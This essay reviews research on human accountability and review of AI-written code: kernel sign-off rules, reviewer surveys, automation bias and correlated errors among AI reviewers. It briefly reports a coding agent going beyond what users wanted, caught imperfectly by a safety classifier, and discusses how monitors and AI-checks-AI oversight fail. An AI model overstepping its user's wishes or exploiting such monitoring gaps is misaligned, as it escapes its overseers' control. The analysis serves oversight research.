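Every kernel patch carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by", followed by a name and an email address. The line began as a response to a copyright dispute, although it looks like an approval. In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. The next year Torvalds introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin, the short statement that the line refers to. The signer certifies that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence, and accepts that the record will stay public. The signer does not certify that the code works. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another line.

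A different line, "Reviewed-by", covers quality. A reviewer who offers it states that they have done a technical review and know of no problem that should keep the patch out. In May 2026 Sashiko's bot sent a message with this statement, and the next morning a maintainer protested in *Stop false review statements*: "As a bot you CANNOT MAKE a Reviewer's statement of oversight" (Kozlowski, 2026). Kozlowski also complained of misleading comments and useless noise. Improving Sashiko would fix those problems but wouldn't answer the first objection, which is that a tool can't vouch for anything, however accurate it is.

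Kernel maintainers applied the same principle to AI at a meeting in late 2025, when they agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that developers should disclose their use of AI. In *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), It's FOSS reports that Sasha Levin, one of the maintainers, promised to document these points but did not promise to enforce them. The resulting document, *AI Coding Assistants*, shipped with Linux 7.0 as part of the kernel documentation. It bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by lines, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin.

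The Linux kernel documentation requires whoever submits a patch to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. The signature used to certify only where the code came from. For AI-assisted patches, it now also implies that the signer has read the code, but it looks the same whether they skimmed the code or studied it carefully.

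The original policy also asked developers to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" line. Posch reports that maintainers decided to drop that requirement in October 2026, though Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called this a proposal the following day. Maintainers still want authors to say how they made a patch, but in the covering email instead of the permanent record of changes. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI wrote the code. This is exaggerated, because old emails stay in public archives, but comparing the bug rates of AI-written and hand-written patches will become harder. The change doesn't affect the signer's responsibility. Ferreira's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review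 process* (2026) covers an earlier dispute over Sashiko, in which Torvalds insisted in July that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects".

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, has a stricter policy called "human in the loop". Contributors may use any AI tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to look at it, and they must label contributions that contain a substantial amount of AI-generated content. They remain the authors and are fully accountable for the work. They must also be able to answer questions about it during review. The kernel's AI document doesn't require this last step, which lets reviewers find out whether the contributor understands the code. Morton's proposal would have had a similar effect, since an author can't answer Sashiko sensibly without knowing what the patch does.

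The two projects differ more on AI reviewers. LLVM's policy forbids automated tools from posting review comments that a person hasn't checked, so a bot that works like Sashiko would break it. The kernel lets the bot comment freely but allows only people to sign off. LLVM's rule protects reviewers from noise, but it also means a person must check every bug the AI finds before it is posted, which takes up time that AI review was meant to save.

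Rules of this kind are now fairly common. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, in which 118 had policies on AI. Of those, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Companies have similar rules, such as "You land it, you own it" on Anthropic's Claude Code team (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

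### When the signer becomes a crumple zone

Such rules can leave a person to take the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes cases like this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The person protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

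One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators believed it was closed, made things worse, and took much of the public blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude had to take over. In both cases the people made real mistakes, but Elish objects that others blamed whoever was nearest the controls and overlooked the design that had made those mistakes likely.

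Signing a patch without checking it often doesn't fit this description. A developer who asks an AI for a kernel patch chooses the tool and the size of the patch, and decides when to send it. Nobody at the kernel project sets a deadline, so the developer can spend another week reading, or give up. If they sign without reading and the patch breaks something, they had control and didn't use it, which is ordinary carelessness. By making the submitter responsible, the kernel's rule puts the blame on the person best placed to prevent the problem.

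The fit is better for someone who has to approve what others send. Suppose a company requires human approval for each of the 60 changes its agents produce a day, and one engineer has two hours to review them, which is two minutes per change. The engineer can't read them properly and can't refuse them all without stopping the team. When a bad change gets through, the record shows who approved it but not how little time they had. The company can name the engineer in the incident report and leave the arrangement that made the failure likely unchanged. A kernel maintainer flooded with AI-written patches is somewhere in between, because they can let patches wait, but every week of waiting brings complaints.

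Even a signer who reads every line has no real control over the outcome if the AI misses only defects that people can't see either. Blaming them for such a defect is no fairer than blaming the operators for the misleading light. Judging a particular signature requires knowing whether the signer could have found the defect with the time and information they had, and whether they could have refused to sign without being punished. If the answer to either is no, at least part of the blame belongs to whoever designed the process. The law may divide the blame differently.

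A signature is useful even if the signer hasn't checked the code. Users and other developers can see from it whom to ask about the code and who is expected to fix it. The signer may also be more careful, knowing that they will be expected to answer questions and make repairs.

### What reviewers want before they approve

Reviewers seem to care a good deal about who will own the code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mostly by AI. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause review for 14.6% of respondents when a person wrote the change, and for 29.3% when AI wrote most of it.

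About 65% of them trusted AI-written changes less at the start, and 61.1% said they required more proof before approving them. If some doubt remained at the end, 19.4% would block a human-written change and 43.9% an AI-written one. They put less weight on test coverage, which is reasonable because an AI that misunderstands the task can write tests with the same misunderstanding. Instead, 55.2% said working through the critical cases in their heads would be enough evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. Some would rewrite part of the code themselves to check difficult logic.

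When a person writes a change, reviewers rely partly on the author's track record and knowledge of that area of the code. Those cues help less when an AI wrote the change, so respondents looked at the expertise of the person who had instructed the AI and at whether the change was small enough to follow. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which uses the same survey, Rahman and colleagues report that respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it came with a clear purpose and real testing, and if an identifiable person would respond to comments and maintain the code after it merged.

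A kernel signature meets part of that demand because it identifies a person whom the policy holds responsible, but it provides none of the evidence. A submitter could add the evidence to the covering email by listing the cases they had worked through by hand and the tests they had run, separately from anything the AI had only asserted. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools make the same separation.

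The survey records what people say they do, and some may say they approve changes carefully because that is the respectable answer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to doubt such answers. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept code revisions, some labelled as written by a person and some as written by AI. The label had no statistically detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

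## How carefully people check AI-written code, and what their overrides achieve

Reviewers say they want more proof before approving AI-written code, but most pull requests written by coding agents on GitHub show no sign that anyone asked for it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, all from open-source projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% showed some human involvement.

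Even the 16% overstates how much people checked, because it includes comments as slight as "thanks". Of the comments people left, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error.

Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written changes within the same projects, and people were visibly involved in almost the same share of each (30.1% and 30.8%). Human review leaves few traces in those projects, whoever wrote the code, so the low share for AI-written changes doesn't by itself show that people approve them without checking. People did take part differently, however. Among the changes that got a review, people worked without any AI reviewer on 25% of the human-written ones and only 8% of the AI-written ones.

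Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, started from the same dataset, AIDev, and found a much wider gap. Of the merged changes that people had opened with an agent's help, 79% had no comment or review from anyone except the author and bots, compared with 19.8% of merged changes made without AI. The AI-assisted changes also merged faster. When the contributor had written none of the project's existing code, AI-assisted changes took an average of 0.18 days to merge (a little over four hours), compared with 3.68 days for changes made without AI.

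This is odd, because newcomers' code normally attracts the most comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have involved easier tasks. Many of the "newcomers" also may not have been new. A stranger can't usually get code into someone else's project within hours, so some of these people probably merged their own work into a project they had just started or already belonged to under another username.

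The measured rate of human feedback also depends on whose comments the researchers counted. When an agent opened a pull request from its own bot account, fewer than 2% of the merged changes lacked human feedback. In those cases, the researchers counted comments from the developer who gave the agent its task. They didn't count that developer's comments when the pull request came from the developer's own account, because the developer was then its author.

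The two studies may disagree because they used different sets of human-written changes for comparison. Duma and colleagues used a sample of 5,574 changes that the dataset's creators had selected to resemble the AI-written ones. Gao and colleagues used about 140,000 merged changes, so large projects with strict review rules probably had more influence on their result.

### What reviewers say about their own checking

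Open-source records reveal little about companies, where a manager may require an approval for every change. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied reviewers inside a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they picked for their heavy review loads, and then collected 2,590 survey answers in July and August 2026. Respondents who had worked there or elsewhere before AI coding tools also compared the two periods:

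| Problem in review | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI coding | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Over a third of reviewers admit that they regularly review less thoroughly than they want to. One interviewee said authors are in a rush and "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written fix to a mail program that solved the problem but broke the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed only after merging the fix.

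Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This could be a sensible division of labour, with AI fixing small mistakes first, or it could mean that people no longer have time to read the code line by line. The interviews contain examples of both.

Developers who used AI review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest people adopt it first. Users still liked it, and 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews. But 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. The developers had found useful ways to deal with noisy, wordy or inaccurate AI comments, but Newman and colleagues report no helpful strategy for overreliance.

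People who generate code with AI are no more careful. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Almost all had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, but those who said they read more carefully reported this less often. The correlation was −0.53, where −1 would mean that more careful reading always went with fewer such bugs. Both measures rely on people's memories, and people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer mistakes.

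### Why silence and speed don't prove rubber-stamping

Silent approval was common before agents wrote much code. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) found that 64.7% of pull requests in five large software projects had reviews with no comments. When the researchers read a sample by hand, they judged the silent reviews superficial 3.5 times as often as the commented ones. Pull request authors also added more commits after a silent approval, so some of the merged code was newer than the review.

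Yet developers did not reopen the related issues significantly more often after a silent review. If silence usually meant that a reviewer had let defects through, we would expect more failed fixes and more reopened issues. Reopened issues are a crude measure, since many defects surface as new issues months later, but the result is evidence against treating every silent approval as a failure.

As with the silent approvals at Google, the record looks the same whether or not anyone read the code, and a quick approval may only mean that the change was small. The approval rate is no better evidence of careful review. If one change in 50 contains a serious defect, a perfect reviewer would block about two changes in 100 and someone who approves everything would block none, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

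Planting defects gives a much clearer measure of how carefully people check code. A tester puts a known defect into a change, sends it for review in the usual way, and records whether the reviewer objects. The reviewer must not know which changes are tests, and the tester must ensure the defect never reaches users. Out of 20 such changes, a reviewer who finds half the defects will block about ten, while one who approves everything will block none.

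Researchers don't always count how many bugs reviewers find, even in experiments where the bugs were planted. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, so partway through the researchers made at least one comment compulsory. But they were studying bias, and they measured ratings and the number of comments rather than the number of bugs found.

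A note that the author had used AI changed neither of these. Some participants may have overlooked the note, but the result fits poorly with surveys in which reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-assisted code. The author's job title did matter, as identical code got higher ratings for quality, readability and security when it appeared to come from a principal engineer instead of a beginner. This suggests that a senior developer's careless use of AI might get an easier review than a junior's.

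Reviewers may spend longer on code they think an AI wrote without reading it more closely. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer on a passage when it carried the label, but the jumps their eyes made between points stayed the same length. Those jumps usually get shorter when people read in detail. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

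### What changes when the AI reviews first

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues, ranging from logic bugs to documentation that didn't match the code, in twelve small programs. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started with a review by OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to.

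The last third simulated a perfect AI reviewer. The researchers wrote a review that named every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatically generated.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
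| Time taken, on average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that drew comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With GPT-4's help, people reported more issues but did not find a larger share of the planted ones. The additional issues tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated their severity at 1.6 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones.

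The 50% in the middle column is worse than it looks, because GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of the planted issues on average. People working alone found half of the planted issues. If people using GPT-4's reviews had found half of the issues it missed, the total would have reached about 71%. Instead, they added roughly 8 percentage points, or about one in seven of the missed issues. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians and the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder to see. Still, reviewers seem to have found a far smaller share of the issues GPT-4 missed than people found of the planted issues when working alone.

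The table's last row suggests why. Reviewers who started from scratch commented on many different parts of the code, while those who started with an AI review mostly stayed near the lines it had flagged. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it oneself would have shown it was wrong. The bias applies to problems the AI misses as well as to the more familiar cases of false alarms and mistaken answers. When an AI reviewer raises nothing about a line, it gives the impression that the line is fine, and a reviewer who moves on has accepted that impression.

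These reviewers took longer than the people without AI, partly because they had to read each AI comment and check it against the code. The difference was not statistically significant, with only 24 reviews in each group, but *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from everyday work at a company that introduced an AI reviewer. Developers resolved 73.8% of its comments, and the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

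Current AI reviewers miss less than GPT-4 did, so the perfect review is more relevant to the future. The developers kept all of its findings and still spent nearly an hour on each program, even though the review had already listed every planted issue. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if an otherwise perfect review had contained one serious mistake, which is the situation a company with an excellent AI reviewer would face.

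### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic has published figures on careless approval, though they concern permission requests rather than merges. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

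Even careful users would have a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is more revealing. People will push back when they have a whole plan to consider, but they seldom do so when the same agent repeatedly interrupts them to ask about a single command.

Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it changed the text of a permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier, an AI system that checks each action before it happens, blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

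The results also show how much depends on the rule for combining the two:

| Who can block a command | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| The classifier alone | 937 of 1,053 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 of 1,053 (89.6%) |

People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, so they added almost nothing as an extra safeguard. But if the person had the final say and judged as the testers did, the result would be the one in the first row, however good the classifier was. The testers had no warning from the classifier, though, and a warning would probably make people more careful.

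Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so the figure may be higher than 13.6% for an engineer whose command could delete the company's database. In a harder test, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

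These figures are a poor measure of how well people review pull requests. A permission request interrupts someone mid-task, concerns one command and takes seconds to answer. A pull request can wait, often goes to a colleague who hasn't worked on the change, and comes with test results and an explanation. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to pull requests too, since a reviewer with 60 changes in the queue also has to make a long series of approvals, and almost all of the changes are fine.

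### What happens when people overrule a better machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. The combination usually did better than people alone. But on average it did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

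The average includes both gains and losses, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%.

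A little arithmetic shows why. Let A be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let f be the share of the AI's mistakes that the person fixes, and s the share of its correct answers that the person spoils by overruling them. The accuracy of the two together is

**A + (1 − A) × f − A × s**

Overruling the AI therefore helps only if (1 − A) × f is larger than A × s, which means f / s must be greater than A / (1 − A). If the AI is right 60% of the time, the person has to be more than 1.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio must exceed 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. As the AI improves, people need to be far more selective about overruling it, while its remaining mistakes become rarer and probably harder to recognise.

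Experts struggle with this as well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treated them as independent evidence although both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, cases should usually go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

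In the same experiment, radiologists' diagnoses did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. In code review, the equivalent would be knowing what a customer asked for or why an earlier design failed. A reviewer who overrules the AI because of such knowledge has much better grounds than one who has only read the same code and disagrees.

The meta-analysis may be an imperfect guide to merge decisions. Its experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's models, and many involved simple classification tasks. They mostly measured accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. In a merge decision, blocking a good change usually delays work, while merging a bad one can cause a production incident.

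Suppose an AI approves 100 changes, of which 99 are fine and one is dangerous. A person then reviews them all, has a 50% chance of catching the dangerous one, and wrongly blocks five good ones. Accuracy falls from 99% to 94.5% on average. But if each wrongly blocked change costs $200 and the dangerous one would cost $20,000, the person prevents an average loss of $10,000 at a cost of $1,000 plus the time spent reviewing. Letting the person decide may therefore be well worth it even though it lowers accuracy.

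The costs are reversed when the AI objects and a person merges anyway. A correct override avoids a $200 delay and a wrong one causes a $20,000 loss, so overriding pays only if the person is right more than 99% of the time. A company could reasonably let any reviewer block a change that the AI has approved, but ask for a written reason or a second opinion before anyone dismisses the AI's warning about a serious defect. If the AI often objects to good changes, however, people will learn to dismiss its warnings.

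### Remedies for careless approval

To keep reviewers from looking mainly where the AI has commented, Tufano and colleagues recommend withholding its comments until the reviewers have finished, though they didn't test this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the general idea in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient substitutions for meals with help from an AI. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs made people rely less on wrong suggestions than showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

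Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, built two versions of an AI review tool for the company WirelessCar. One opened with the AI's review, and the other responded only when the developer asked questions. Developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Reviewing code before seeing the AI's comments also removes any chance of saving time, so a company could reserve this approach for changes where a missed defect would be expensive.

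Smaller changes should help reviewers because their attention runs out. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fregnan and colleagues had 106 practitioners and students review changes to several files, shown in varying order. People were more likely to find a bug in a file they saw early. Splitting a large change lets reviewers see more of its files early, as long as they don't review all the pieces in one sitting. But only 18% of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question about such limits had used or seen a rule that blocks changes above a certain size or complexity.

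The same developers most often favored a different remedy, expecting authors to review their own work, by hand or with an AI tool, before sending it to anyone else. Of those asked, 27% put this among their two most helpful strategies, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether reviewers then found more defects. Self-review would at least get authors to read their code, which many no longer do.

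Trials of other ideas have had mixed results. Tufano and colleagues cite a study of 183 students in which turning code review into a game did not improve its quality. In a trial with only 11 people, reviewers found more bugs and worked faster when they used a tool that traced which other parts of a program a change would affect. A rule requiring reviewers to comment, like the one Butler and colleagues introduced, prevents silent approval, but a reviewer can satisfy it by remarking on a variable name.

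Reviewers miss defects partly because real ones are so rare, so planting more can help fix the problem as well as measure it. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) studied people searching images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed far more targets when only 1–2% of the images contained one than when half did. They had become more willing to answer that nothing was there, though their eyesight was no worse. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice sessions worked when targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. The benefit lasted into the following stretches where targets were rare.

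A software team could copy this by giving reviewers a short set of changes each week, many of them defective, and telling them immediately which ones were. Finding a logic error takes more reasoning than spotting a knife in a bag, so the benefit might be smaller. Reviewers who expect more defects will also raise more false alarms, and the practice takes up review time, which most teams are already short of.

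## When AI reviewers miss the same defects

A company that doesn't trust people to check AI-written code carefully could add a second AI reviewer instead. This helps only if the second reviewer catches defects that the first one missed. The best-known evidence on this kind of problem dates from 1986 and concerns human programmers.

Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions will both fail on one input in a million. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed.

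### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size), and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

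The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Using two universities didn't help much either, because all the shared faults in the first analysis appeared at both.

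About half of the faults affected more than one program, and many came from the harder geometry. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the programs used numbers with limited precision, so some borderline cases came out wrong. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

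Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes on them even when they work separately. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch the ordinary slips, leaving mostly the mistakes that many people make. The same could happen in code review, where the tests and the first reviewer remove the easy defects before a second reviewer sees the change.

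The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Monperrus is the researcher who wants agents to approve most changes, provided several agree. The team used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle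 through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced failures: on average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three deciding by majority failed 131 times. The gain came largely from outvoting unusually bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Those 419 failures probably came from the shared circle mistake, which a vote can't correct when two of the three programs make it.

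### How much a second reviewer adds

Both experiments concern writing code, but the same arithmetic applies to reviewing it. Let a be the share of defects that one reviewer misses and b the share that another misses. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss defects independently and rises as they miss more of the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for the probability that both miss a defect:

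**ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))**

The first term, ab, is what two independent reviewers would both miss. The second term is the extra amount due to correlated failure.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, only 1% of defects get past both. If the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, 5.5% do. If a person who misses 60% of defects, independently of the first AI, replaces the second AI, 6% of defects get past both reviewers. This person is therefore nearly as useful as the second AI would be at r = 0.5, despite missing six times as many defects alone.

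| Correlation with the first AI (r) | Missed by both AIs | Missed by the AI and the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 8.9% |
| 0.27 | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | Not possible |

The person's column stops at a correlation of 0.27 because the first AI misses only 10% of defects, so the two can't both miss more than 10%. At that correlation, the person misses every defect the AI misses. A fairly weak correlation is therefore enough to make a mediocre human reviewer useless as a backup. At the same correlation, a good second AI can still catch many of the defects the first one misses.

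When two reviewers have the same miss rate a and their misses have correlation r, the second catches a share (1 − a)(1 − r) of the defects the first missed. With a at 10%, that share is 90% if r is 0 and 45% if r is 0.5. As AI reviewers improve and a shrinks, the share gets closer to 1 − r, so the correlation matters more.

### Why people may miss what the AI misses

The comparison above favors the person because it assumes that people and AI miss different things. Some defects are hard for anyone to see, and people and AI made very similar mistakes in two experiments. In the 1986 experiment, students compared cosines instead of angles, and limited precision changed the result. In the 2026 one, some AI-written programs compared a different but mathematically equivalent angle, with the same effect. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' grasp of numerical analysis, while Ron and colleagues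 blame an ambiguity in the specification.

A human reviewer and an AI reviewer usually also read the same changed lines and the same description of the change, so a wrong description can mislead both. Much of what language models learned about code came from code and discussions that people wrote, including the mistakes in them. Tufano and colleagues found that a person who reads the AI's review first tends to look where the AI looked. This makes the two more likely to miss the same defects.

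In Chenyang Yang and colleagues' test on open-source bugs, people missed 50 of every 100 bugs, the best AI missed about 28, and both missed about 18, which implies an r of about 0.17. In the example, a person with that correlation would lower the joint miss rate from 10% to 8.5%, catching about 15% of what the AI missed, compared with 40% for an independent person. As before, the even split between caught and missed bugs makes these estimates rough.

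### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

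This result measures how often two models agree when both are mistaken, not how often both are mistaken, so it isn't the r in the formula. A reviewer can miss a defect in only one way, so two reviewers that miss the same defect always agree. The result is still a reason to doubt that models from different companies think very differently.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

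Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The researchers worry that as AI mistakes become harder for people to find, we will rely more on AI to check AI, just as the checks become less independent. Their evidence on mistakes comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, so it doesn't establish that today's code reviewers follow the same trend.

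More recent work measures r directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth:

**n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

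By this measure, nine judges count as 2.2 votes, and Kohli could not have raised that above 2.6 by adding more judges like them. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators did better on the same measure, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions. But the annotators' majority view also defined the right answer, so most of them could not be wrong together.

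Choosing models from different families may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true, and used two methods to read their judgements. With one method, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

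The formula shows why the gain is small. In the example with two 10% miss rates, cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%, and using a slightly worse reviewer as the second model could cancel that out. The share of false statements that both models accepted varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A company would learn more from testing a particular pair on its own past defects than from checking which lab made each model.

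Groups of three or more reviewers can have the same correlation between every pair but very different chances of all failing at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) recommends measuring directly how often the whole group fails.

### Second opinions on code

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to testing a second AI reviewer. Song used 30 pieces of Claude's work, including Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A new Claude session and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two Claude sessions found 42.7%.

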